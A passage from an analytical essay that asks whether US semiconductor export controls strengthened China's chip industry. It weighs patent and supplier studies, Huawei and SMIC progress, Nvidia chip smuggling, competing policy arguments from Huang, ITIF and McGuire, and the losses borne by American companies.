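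Several other papers report that listed companies increased their "R&D intensity", meaning research spending divided by assets or sales. Hayakawa and Yang (2025) explain in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* that this ratio can rise simply because assets fall. A company that spends 10 on research and has assets of 100 has an intensity of 10 percent. If its assets shrink to 80 and its research spending stays the same, the intensity rises to 12.5 percent. In their data for 2015 to 2022, assets fell after listing and research spending didn't change significantly. The companies under the strictest licensing policy also received more government subsidies, which may have helped them keep their research spending steady.

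Huawei did spend more on research after the listing, but its budget had already been growing for years. According to Hayakawa and Yang, it rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018, and then to 161.5 billion in 2022. The budget grew by about 14 billion yuan a year before the listing and 15 billion a year after it. In percentage terms, growth slowed from 19 percent a year to 12. Asia Times reports that Ren put the figure at 180 billion in 2025. Huawei kept increasing its research budget even when sales collapsed in 2021, which took determination and savings, but the figures show no sudden new effort.

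### When restrictions did lead to more innovation

The strongest evidence for Xu's claim comes from an older and narrower rule. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then removed 18 after a review. Economists could then compare Chinese companies that had been importing products in the 59 restricted categories with companies that had imported only products in the 18 removed ones.

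Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, followed both groups from 2001 to 2013. Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90 percent relative to their earlier average. Other countries made up only some of the loss, since imports from the whole world fell by 55 percent. The affected companies then spent 49 percent more on research than the comparison group and filed 41 percent more patents, and the gap grew over time. Liu and colleagues also looked at Chinese companies that had been supplying them with similar goods:

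| Change in patent filings | Companies that had imported the goods | Their Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the restricted goods | +65% | +361% |
| Other subjects | +42% | No significant change |

The suppliers started from a low base, but they increased their research on exactly the products that the United States had stopped selling.

The 18 spared products aren't a perfect comparison. Officials chose them partly because they had less military value, or because China could buy them elsewhere, and demand for such goods might have developed differently even without the sanctions. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with more closely matched companies and other methods, which makes this less of a worry.

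A bigger question is whether 2007 is comparable to 2019, because the 2007 rule restricted specific goods and let companies otherwise carry on as before, while the Entity List names the company itself. Huawei lost American parts and software at once, then its foundry and many of its foreign customers. A company that lacks one part can have its engineers work on a replacement, but if it lacks most of its parts, it must first find a way to keep selling anything. That probably explains much of the difference between the rise in patents after 2007 and the fall that Cao and colleagues found.

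Researchers agree more about the effect on suppliers. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents among Chinese companies whose technologies feed into the restricted fields, and a fall among companies that build on those fields. Han and colleagues report the same pattern, in which listed companies and those downstream of them lost profits and produced fewer inventions, while upstream companies became more productive and did more original research. Both teams used patent citations rather than sales to identify upstream companies, so an "upstream" company doesn't necessarily sell anything to a listed one. Still, their findings and the 2007 results are consistent with the demand that lost imports created for toolmakers such as Naura.

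*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, combines three American control lists with a database of who supplies whom. After a listing, Chinese companies broke off relations with American suppliers and formed new ones with Chinese suppliers. Their total number of suppliers hardly changed, so Chinese suppliers were replacing American ones.

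Chinese companies also bought more from other foreign suppliers. Non-American suppliers to the listed companies increased their revenue, especially those in countries allied with the United States. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, which sold more lithography machines to Chinese companies until the Dutch government restricted them. A Chinese company that loses an American supplier can therefore start by ordering more from a Dutch one, which does not strengthen China's own supply chain.

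China has caused the same reaction in other countries. In 2010, after a territorial dispute with Japan, it tightened its export limits on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need in small amounts for magnets, lamps and catalysts. Prices outside China rose to between 10 and 45 times their former level and stayed high for about five years. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) found in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* that companies elsewhere responded by patenting many more ways to use less of these metals or none. Toyota, Honda and Tesla were among those that announced such efforts. Industries that depended heavily on rare earths also increased their exports. Yearly export growth rose by 0.35 percentage points in an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average.

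LogicFolding fits this pattern. Lithography became scarce for Huawei, so it looked for a design that gets more out of each exposure. But in Alfaro and colleagues' economic model, this kind of innovation offset almost all the losses of the countries China had cut off, without leaving them richer overall than if China had kept exporting. Those countries were also better placed than China is. Companies in Japan, Europe and the United States lost reliable access to one group of materials, but they could still buy some at a high price and use the rest of the world's technology, while Chinese chipmakers can't legally buy an EUV machine at any price.

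### What these comparisons leave out

Patent counts are a poor measure of some kinds of progress. A foundry improves its yield through thousands of small adjustments that it prefers to keep secret, and LogicFolding may add only a few more patents to the total than a new phone hinge does. A company that expects to lose its foreign customers also has less reason to pay for patents abroad, so its international filings can fall even if its research is going well. These filings are also a tiny sample, since only about 1 percent of the patents filed in China are also filed in the United States, according to *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026).

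More patents don't necessarily mean a better industry, either. Han and colleagues found that Chinese companies in sectors less connected with American technology filed more patents but had lower profits, productivity and market value. They call this "reinventing the wheel". The phrase fairly describes developing a 7 nm process years after TSMC had one in production, but the process may still be useful to a country that can't buy the existing technology.

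Supplier lists have a different weakness. They show that a relationship exists, but not how much money it involves or how good the product is. Replacing an American etching machine with a Chinese one can add one Chinese name to the list, and so can replacing an American supplier of packing crates with a Chinese one. Some Chinese companies may also stop naming their suppliers after being put on a sanctions list.

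A more basic problem with using any of these results to test Xu's claim about a whole industry is that comparing listed and unlisted Chinese companies can't detect an effect that reaches both. In the invented example, unlisted companies went from 100 patents to 144. If part of that growth came from fear of being listed next, or from subsidies Beijing introduced in response to the controls, then the controls helped the comparison group. The listed companies would appear to lose even if the industry as a whole had gained.

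*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) partly avoids this by comparing whole fields of technology. In the fields the United States restricted, American companies filed 12 to 40 percent fewer patents in China than in other fields. Filings by Chinese applicants at home didn't change significantly. This isn't evidence that the restrictions set off a general boom in Chinese invention or that they suppressed it.

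The trade war also brought high American tariffs on Chinese goods in the same years as the sanctions. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation* that companies more exposed to the tariffs filed fewer patents and moved away from American lines of research. Han and colleagues found that Chinese dependence on American technology had peaked earlier, in about 2009. They measured dependence by the rate at which each country's patents cite the other's.

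Most of the data also stop too early. Cao and colleagues could follow companies listed in 2019 for at most two years, and Hayakawa and Yang's figures end in 2022, just as the United States extended its controls to all of China. Albertson and colleagues' records run to 2024, but they cover the finances of listed companies, not their inventions or how their Chinese suppliers fared.

### How much of the progress used foreign parts

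Xu credited the United States with the growth of China's supply chain, but much of what Huawei sold in those years came from supply chains outside China.

TSMC's contribution was probably the largest for AI chips. In March 2025 Gregory Allen of CSIS, citing government officials, reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend processor dies, which had reached Huawei through other companies. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, which would have required about 1.8 million dies.

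So in theory, Taiwan could have supplied the processors for every 910C sold until then. But Huawei also put TSMC dies into the older 910B, and SMIC made some of the 910C's dies. Even so, sales of these chips don't measure what SMIC had learned.

Huawei still relies partly on foreign memory, even though its newest processors are made in China. Epoch AI estimates that Ascend chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory provide about 370,000 of Huawei's 870,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 43 percent. This share should fall quickly as the stockpile runs out, so the next two years will be a better test of China's supply chain than the last two were.

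SMIC's 7 nm chips depend on foreign machines. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) reported that SMIC had well over 30 advanced immersion machines from ASML and would have 15 in its first 7 nm factory by mid-2024. Most of the machines were from the same series that TSMC had used to bring its 7 nm process up to more than 100,000 wafers a month. American and Japanese companies were still selling SMIC nearly every other kind of machine it needed, because the same equipment can also make older chips. SMIC's engineers deserve credit for a difficult process, but in 2023 they were running it on largely the same equipment as their foreign competitors.

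China's AI companies kept using Nvidia chips. Patel and colleagues counted hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s, the versions that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules. After the United States banned those exports in October 2023, some chips arrived illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

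On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told the US Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He also said Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards, Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that the chairman, Tim Scott, warned of a possible "cover-up" and that Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

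Smuggled Nvidia chips affect Xu's claim differently from TSMC's dies because they don't inflate Huawei's results. They make China's AI companies look less dependent on domestic hardware than the controls should have made them. If anything, they take orders away from Huawei, although it has had more orders than it can fill.

### Direction, speed or level

The evidence is strongest that the sanctions changed the industry's direction. Before the controls, Huawei was ordering its most advanced chips from TSMC, and SMIC was waiting for an EUV machine. Neither had any reason to plan for SMIC to make Huawei's processors with quadruple patterning and then bond them in pairs. He Tingbo's "not necessarily" leaves open whether Huawei would eventually have folded a chip, but hardly anybody would have chosen to do it with these transistors.

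The sanctions probably made China's chip suppliers develop faster. The 2007 rule, the two studies of upstream companies and Naura's faster growth after 2019 all support this. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* also concludes that the controls made China's push for self-sufficiency more urgent and more unified. The size of the effect is unknown, because Beijing had been spending heavily since 2014 and spent more after 2019, partly in response to the controls. Beijing was determined to have its own chips and might have adopted the same policy a few years later without the sanctions. But by 2019 it had been trying for a long time, and Chinese factories were still buying foreign machines.

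The evidence is weakest for the claim that the controls raised the technical level of China's chips, and they almost certainly lowered the level of Huawei's own. In 2020 Huawei sold phones with a 5 nm processor. Its best phone chip of 2026 is made with 7 nm-family processes, while Apple and Qualcomm, which could still order from TSMC, moved to 3 nm. The effect on Ascend is harder to judge. Without the controls it would have been a better chip, made in Taiwan, but far fewer Chinese customers would have wanted it instead of Nvidia's.

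One rough check is to compare SMIC's progress with a forecast from September 2023, when Patel and colleagues predicted that if the restrictions stayed as they were, SMIC would have a true 5 nm process in 2025 or 2026, with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. The United States tightened the restrictions a month later and again in December 2024. SMIC's newest process reaches about 113 million. The forecast may just have been too optimistic, but a shortfall is also what one would expect if the tighter rules had held SMIC back.

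Only the suppliers of machines and materials may already have reached a higher level than they would have without the controls. They had the least to lose, and they gained customers who used to ignore them. Even for these suppliers, the evidence best supports the claim that American pressure turned Chinese chipmakers towards them and brought their growth forward by an unknown number of years.

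## What the claim proves about export controls

Commentators soon used Xu's thanks in arguments about American policy. Tom's Hardware put the question "Was Jensen right all along?" above its report of the remark, referring to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Tech Policy Press's *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* likewise cites Huawei executives' statements about the American role as evidence that the policy failed.

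According to this argument, the controls made China's chip industry stronger, so they failed and Washington should loosen them. That conclusion follows only if three things are true:

1. The controls caused the growth.
2. Loosening them now would slow it.
3. A more independent Chinese chip industry is a bigger problem for the United States than the computing power that China's AI developers would gain from American chips.

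Xu's remark is evidence only about what the controls did, and the record supports a narrower claim than his. The controls changed Huawei's direction and probably brought forward the growth of its suppliers. Even proof that they caused all of that growth would not settle whether to keep them, since a factory that has spent years getting Chinese machines to work may keep using them after American ones come back on the market.

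### The case made by Jensen Huang and ITIF

Huang called the controls "a failure" at a trade show in Taiwan on 21 May 2025, Deutsche Welle's Chinese service reported. He said that companies unable to get Nvidia's chips would use the next best ones. He expected China's AI market to be worth $50 billion in 2026 and thought it would be a pity if the United States missed out on the tax revenue and jobs.

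By December 2026, Huang was talking more about leadership than about sales. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks to two House committees, in which he warned that restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected market where it could build its scale and standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said.

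The comparison with 5G only partly supports his claim. Huawei grew strong in telecoms in a protected home market, but Beijing provided that protection years before the United States restricted exports to the company.

Two days later, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology, and that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. With the second principle, Huang concedes a good deal to his opponents, because he assumes that the number and quality of a country's chips matter. His disagreement with them is therefore about how large a lead over China the United States needs.

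According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang also said that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America. This fits his principles, since Nvidia has begun shipping Blackwell's successor, Rubin, to American cloud companies.

The most detailed version of the argument comes from ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) argues that Huawei is more innovative than it was before Washington tried to cut off its supplies. Its best example is HarmonyOS, the operating system Huawei launched in August 2019, which now runs on more than a billion devices. Huawei's share of the global telecoms equipment market also rose slightly, from 29 percent in early 2018 to 31 percent in 2024. ITIF thinks the United States was able to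 hold back Japanese chipmakers in the 1980s partly because Japan was an ally and cooperated, whereas China retaliates and pays to keep its companies in business.

Other figures in the same report are less favourable to its thesis. Huawei sold about 20 percent of the world's smartphones in 2019 and 4 percent at the end of 2024. HiSilicon's share of phone processors fell from 16 percent to zero, then recovered to 4 percent. ITIF expected Huawei's upcoming Ascend 910D chip to match Nvidia's H100, but Huawei's main AI chip of 2026 is about half as fast as the H100.

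ITIF's account of why Huawei survived also weakens the claim that the controls made it innovative. According to ITIF, Huawei began preparing in 2012, after a critical report from a House committee, and some of the technology in HarmonyOS dates from 2015 or earlier. Huawei had been preparing for more than six years when the controls began, so it would presumably have developed some of these products anyway, though it might not have pushed customers to use them.

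ITIF would keep limited controls on advanced technology, applied "jointly with allies, or not at all", and it wants more countries to ban Huawei's equipment. Someone could accept all of its evidence and still favour stricter rules on chipmaking machines, provided the Netherlands and Japan agreed to them.

In June 2026, ITIF's *Huawei Chairman Thanks US Sanctions for Fueling China's Chip Breakthroughs* noted that the website WebProNews had cited *Backfire* in an article about Xu's thanks. But *Backfire* relies in part on Huawei's own claims about how well it has replaced American technology, so it is not fully independent evidence for Huawei's story.

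### Thanks and protest

Chinese officials describe the same controls as harmful. On the day Huang called them a failure, China's commerce ministry said the American warning against using Ascend chips seriously damaged the stability of global chip supply chains. On 5 June 2026, a week after Xu's thanks appeared in English, the state news agency Xinhua reported China's complaint that the United States was disrupting chip supply chains by abusing export controls.

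Wang Yong, a professor of international relations at Peking University, made both points in one article for Global Times in November 2026. He complained that Washington had delayed a licence for American machines that the South Korean company SK Hynix wanted for its memory factory in Dalian. SK Hynix had hoped more output there would help pay for two factories in New York State, costing about $45 billion. Wang wrote that "restricting China" was turning into America blocking America. He then argued that the same restrictions only speed up China's innovation, though they may cause Chinese companies short-term difficulties.

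The two positions are compatible because companies in China's chip industry have different interests. When a foundry can't buy American machines, a Chinese toolmaker gains and the foundry loses. Huawei lost TSMC as a manufacturer but gained customers who could no longer count on Nvidia. Xu can sincerely welcome the growth of Chinese suppliers while the ministry sincerely protests on behalf of the companies that have to buy from them.

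A policy can also hurt a country for ten years and leave it better off afterwards, and its government may still object to the losses in those ten years.

Beijing also has a practical reason to want the controls lifted, even if it believes they helped. It can block American chips to protect Huawei, as it has done with the H200, but it can't obtain ASML's EUV machines at all. Without the controls, it could import what China lacked and still keep out products that competed with Chinese companies. Both the protests and the thanks are therefore weak evidence of the controls' net effect on China.

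### Would selling more chips keep China dependent?

Huang's advice assumes that Chinese companies would keep building with American technology if Washington let them buy it. H200 sales were a test of that assumption. After the United States opened the way for them, Nvidia's shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to EconoTimes. That is under $890 million, or fewer than 30,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

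Nvidia reported that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s its American licences covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge on them in the first half of its financial year. American permission was evidently not enough to bring the customers back. A government that wants to avoid depending on a foreign supplier can refuse its goods, and Beijing has more reason to do so when Americans say the sales are meant to create dependence.

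When China turned away the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better ones. Washington then offered a better chip, and Beijing held back most of those as well. Beijing may still be bargaining, now for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But it has kept turning chips away for more than a year while China's own AI developers were short of computing power, and a wish to protect Huawei explains that at least as well.

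If McGuire is right, Beijing would accept a sufficiently good chip. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to sell China just enough to keep it dependent, because the chips Beijing would find hardest to refuse would also add most to China's computing power.

Despite the H200 episode, Huang could be right that the 2022 controls pushed China towards its own chips, even if he is wrong that removing them would now pull it back. If the United States had never restricted AI chips, China's developers might have stayed with Nvidia, and Beijing might have had less reason to interfere. By 2026, both had watched Washington change the rules several times.

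It also matters which controls Washington loosens. Huawei already sells every Ascend chip it can get made, so for now most imported H200s would add to China's computing power without taking sales from Huawei. They could still hurt Huawei somewhat by giving developers less reason to adapt their software to Ascend, but this is the part of Huang's argument for which the H200 has provided the least evidence.

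Selling chipmaking machines would have a different effect. If American, Dutch and Japanese companies could sell them freely to SMIC, Chinese toolmakers would probably lose orders and learn more slowly, while SMIC would make more and better chips for Huawei. The claim that "loosening the controls would slow China's growth" is therefore too vague to be true or false unless we know which part of the chip industry it refers to.

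### Growing and still behind

McGuire's main reply to the whole argument is that Huawei can grow quickly and still fall further behind Nvidia. If Huawei's output rises from 5 units to 8 while Nvidia's rises from 100 to 200, Huawei has grown by 60 percent, but its output has gone from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 4 percent.

McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans at the end of 2025 and found that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. He expected them to be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. The gap may turn out somewhat smaller, because Huawei has since brought its next chip forward. But McGuire calculated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's total computing power. He calls Huawei "evidence that the controls are working".

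He also estimated that unrestricted sales of three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power in a single year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would equal roughly 3.4 times the output that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026.

American officials have made the same case with less reliable numbers. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone made four times as many, but the department was right that China remained far behind.

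### Was delay the aim?

Defenders of the controls can answer Xu that the United States never expected to stop China's chip industry, only to delay it. That fairly describes some of the rules. McGuire says the restrictions on AI chips were meant to keep China from developing or running AI models on a large scale, and CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists impairing China's abilities in AI and supercomputing among the goals of the October 2022 rules. By that standard, China's shortage of AI chips makes the controls a partial success, however fast Huawei is growing.

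Some expected more from the controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on the lessons of Cold War export controls, quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as saying that such controls could "even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities". It also collects press descriptions of the earlier measures against Huawei, including "lethal blow" and "decimated". Journalists' language isn't government policy, but ITIF maintains that American officials did want to cripple the company. If they did, Huawei's recovery means that the measures failed, and calling their aim "delay" lowers the standard afterward.

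The October 2022 and December 2024 rules also aimed to limit China's ability to manufacture advanced chips. The controls have slowed SMIC's production of these chips but have not stopped it.

Whether a delay is worth having depends on what happens during it. McGuire says that the computing power needed to train a leading AI model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Over three years that comes to:

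4.2 × 4.2 × 4.2 ≈ 74

If the trend holds, a country that gets a given amount of computing power three years late will get it when the leading models need about 74 times as much. McGuire adds that DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint. Tom's Hardware agrees that the ban delayed Chinese AI by a few years, but points out that Chinese companies are still making competitive models.

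Much of the dispute depends on how long people expect the competition to last, and Xu's remark doesn't help settle that. People who think the next few years of AI will be decisive have good reason to accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s in exchange for a weaker Chinese AI industry now, while those who expect a contest lasting decades will care more about who can make chips at the end of it.

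### Tighter rules from the same premise

Some members of Congress share Huang's worry about a strong Chinese chip industry but draw the opposite conclusion. If China has grown by running foreign machines, Washington can try to cut off more of them. The MATCH Act, which has sponsors from both parties, is meant to do this. On 4 December 2026 the chairmen of two House committees demanded that Congress pass export-control legislation before the end of the year, but they did not specify a bill.

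Support for restricting finished chips is just as broad. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips are reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, said she had never met an American of either party who wanted China's military to use American AI technology against the United States. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

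Stricter rules on machines would send more orders to Chinese toolmakers, which is the risk Xu's remark describes. The sponsors are betting that those companies can't improve fast enough to replace what the foundries lose. That looks like a reasonable bet for lithography over the next several years, but a much worse one for etching and cleaning machines, where Chinese suppliers already compete seriously.

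### What American companies have lost

The best-known costs are write-offs on chips that Nvidia and AMD designed for China and then could not sell there. The largest cost estimate is for the many companies that used to supply Huawei.

| Who lost | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (H20, 2025) | $4.5 billion | Charge for one quarter, after a warning of up to $5.5 billion |
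| AMD (2025) | $800 million | Lost sales, according to Tom's Hardware |
| Nvidia (H200, 2026) | $0.4 billion | Charge over half a year in which China restricted imports |
| Huawei's American suppliers (2021–2024) | At least $33 billion | ITIF's estimate of lost sales |

Nvidia can easily bear its part. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 103 percent more than a year earlier. At that rate, it takes in $4.5 billion about every three and a half days. Losing the Chinese market matters more, since China used to provide 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue. But while other customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, it can usually sell them the chips it can't sell in China. The loss would hurt more if demand elsewhere weakened, or if Huawei used its home market to become a competitor abroad.

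ITIF's estimate of $33 billion in lost sales depends on an assumption about Huawei's spending. American suppliers received roughly 33 percent of Huawei's operating costs before the restrictions. ITIF assumed that they received 15 percent between 2021 and 2024, although anecdotal evidence suggested 5 to 10 percent, and counted the difference as lost. It also allowed for the possibility that Huawei would have dropped American suppliers by 2027 anyway. The estimate averages about $8 billion a year, which is plausible because American exports to Huawei exceeded $11 billion when the United States put it on the Entity List.

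Some suppliers depended heavily on Huawei. Qorvo, which makes radio chips for phones, got 13 percent of its revenue from Huawei in 2019 and 5 percent in 2021. It reported no significant sales to Huawei after that. Other companies lost business in China without any direct link to the controls on Huawei. A few months after the listing, Cisco's executives said that Chinese state-owned companies had stopped inviting it to bid for contracts.

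Among makers of chip equipment, ITIF's main example is Teradyne, an American company whose machines test finished chips. Huawei could no longer buy from Teradyne, but it could buy from Advantest, a Japanese competitor that the American rules did not restrict. Advantest's share of the world market rose from 43 percent in 2020 to 58 percent in 2024, and Teradyne's fell by about as much. Teradyne's revenue fell from $3.7 billion in 2021 to $2.7 billion in 2023. The loss of Huawei's business is unlikely to explain all of this, since the boom in AI chips changed the demand for test equipment in the same years. The business that Teradyne lost went to Japan, so it is evidence that the controls hurt an American company but doesn't show that China's chip industry grew.

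Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* goes further and predicts that the 2022 controls will "cripple" American toolmakers. It cites the New York Fed study of Chinese companies' suppliers, which also found that export controls impose significant costs on the American firms whose technology they are meant to protect. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* argues that lost sales matter less than whether American companies fall behind their competitors, so controls should stop foreign companies from taking over the business. The critics at ITIF and the defenders at CSIS largely agree on this point, and Teradyne's experience supports it.

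ITIF (2025) modelled what would happen if American chip companies lost all their sales in China, a scenario that goes far beyond the actual controls. They would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. According to ITIF's summary, South Korean companies would gain $21 billion, European ones $15 billion, Taiwanese ones $14 billion and Japanese ones $12 billion, a total of $62 billion, or about four-fifths of the American loss. So even in a model designed to show the damage from cutting off China, most of the lost sales go to American allies rather than Chinese chipmakers.

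### What Huawei and Nvidia gain if people believe it

Huawei and Nvidia compete for the same customers, yet both benefit from the claim that American pressure made Huawei strong. Nvidia can cite it when asking Washington for permission to sell chips in China. Huawei can use it to persuade Chinese customers that its Ascend chips have a future and to persuade Chinese officials that their support is working.

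Huawei and Nvidia have different interests in how Washington acts on the claim that sanctions strengthened China's chip industry. If Washington allowed more Nvidia chips into China, Huawei would face a stronger competitor unless Beijing kept them out. Nvidia, in turn, would face much better Ascend chips if Washington let TSMC work for Huawei again. Xu's thanks therefore make little sense as lobbying for the policy that Huang wants.

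Senator Warren accuses Huang of having spent years raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security. His past statements are a reason to check his claims. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress's Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026) notes that he used to argue there was "no evidence" of Nvidia chips being diverted to China, and he has since acknowledged the smuggling. But his financial interest doesn't make him wrong. Huang said that Chinese companies would turn to domestic chips if they couldn't rely on Nvidia's, and the market figures support this. There is much less support for his belief that more sales would reverse the shift.

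The same applies to those who want to keep the controls. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese AI developers, which would be stronger with more Nvidia chips, so it also stands to gain from the policy he recommends.
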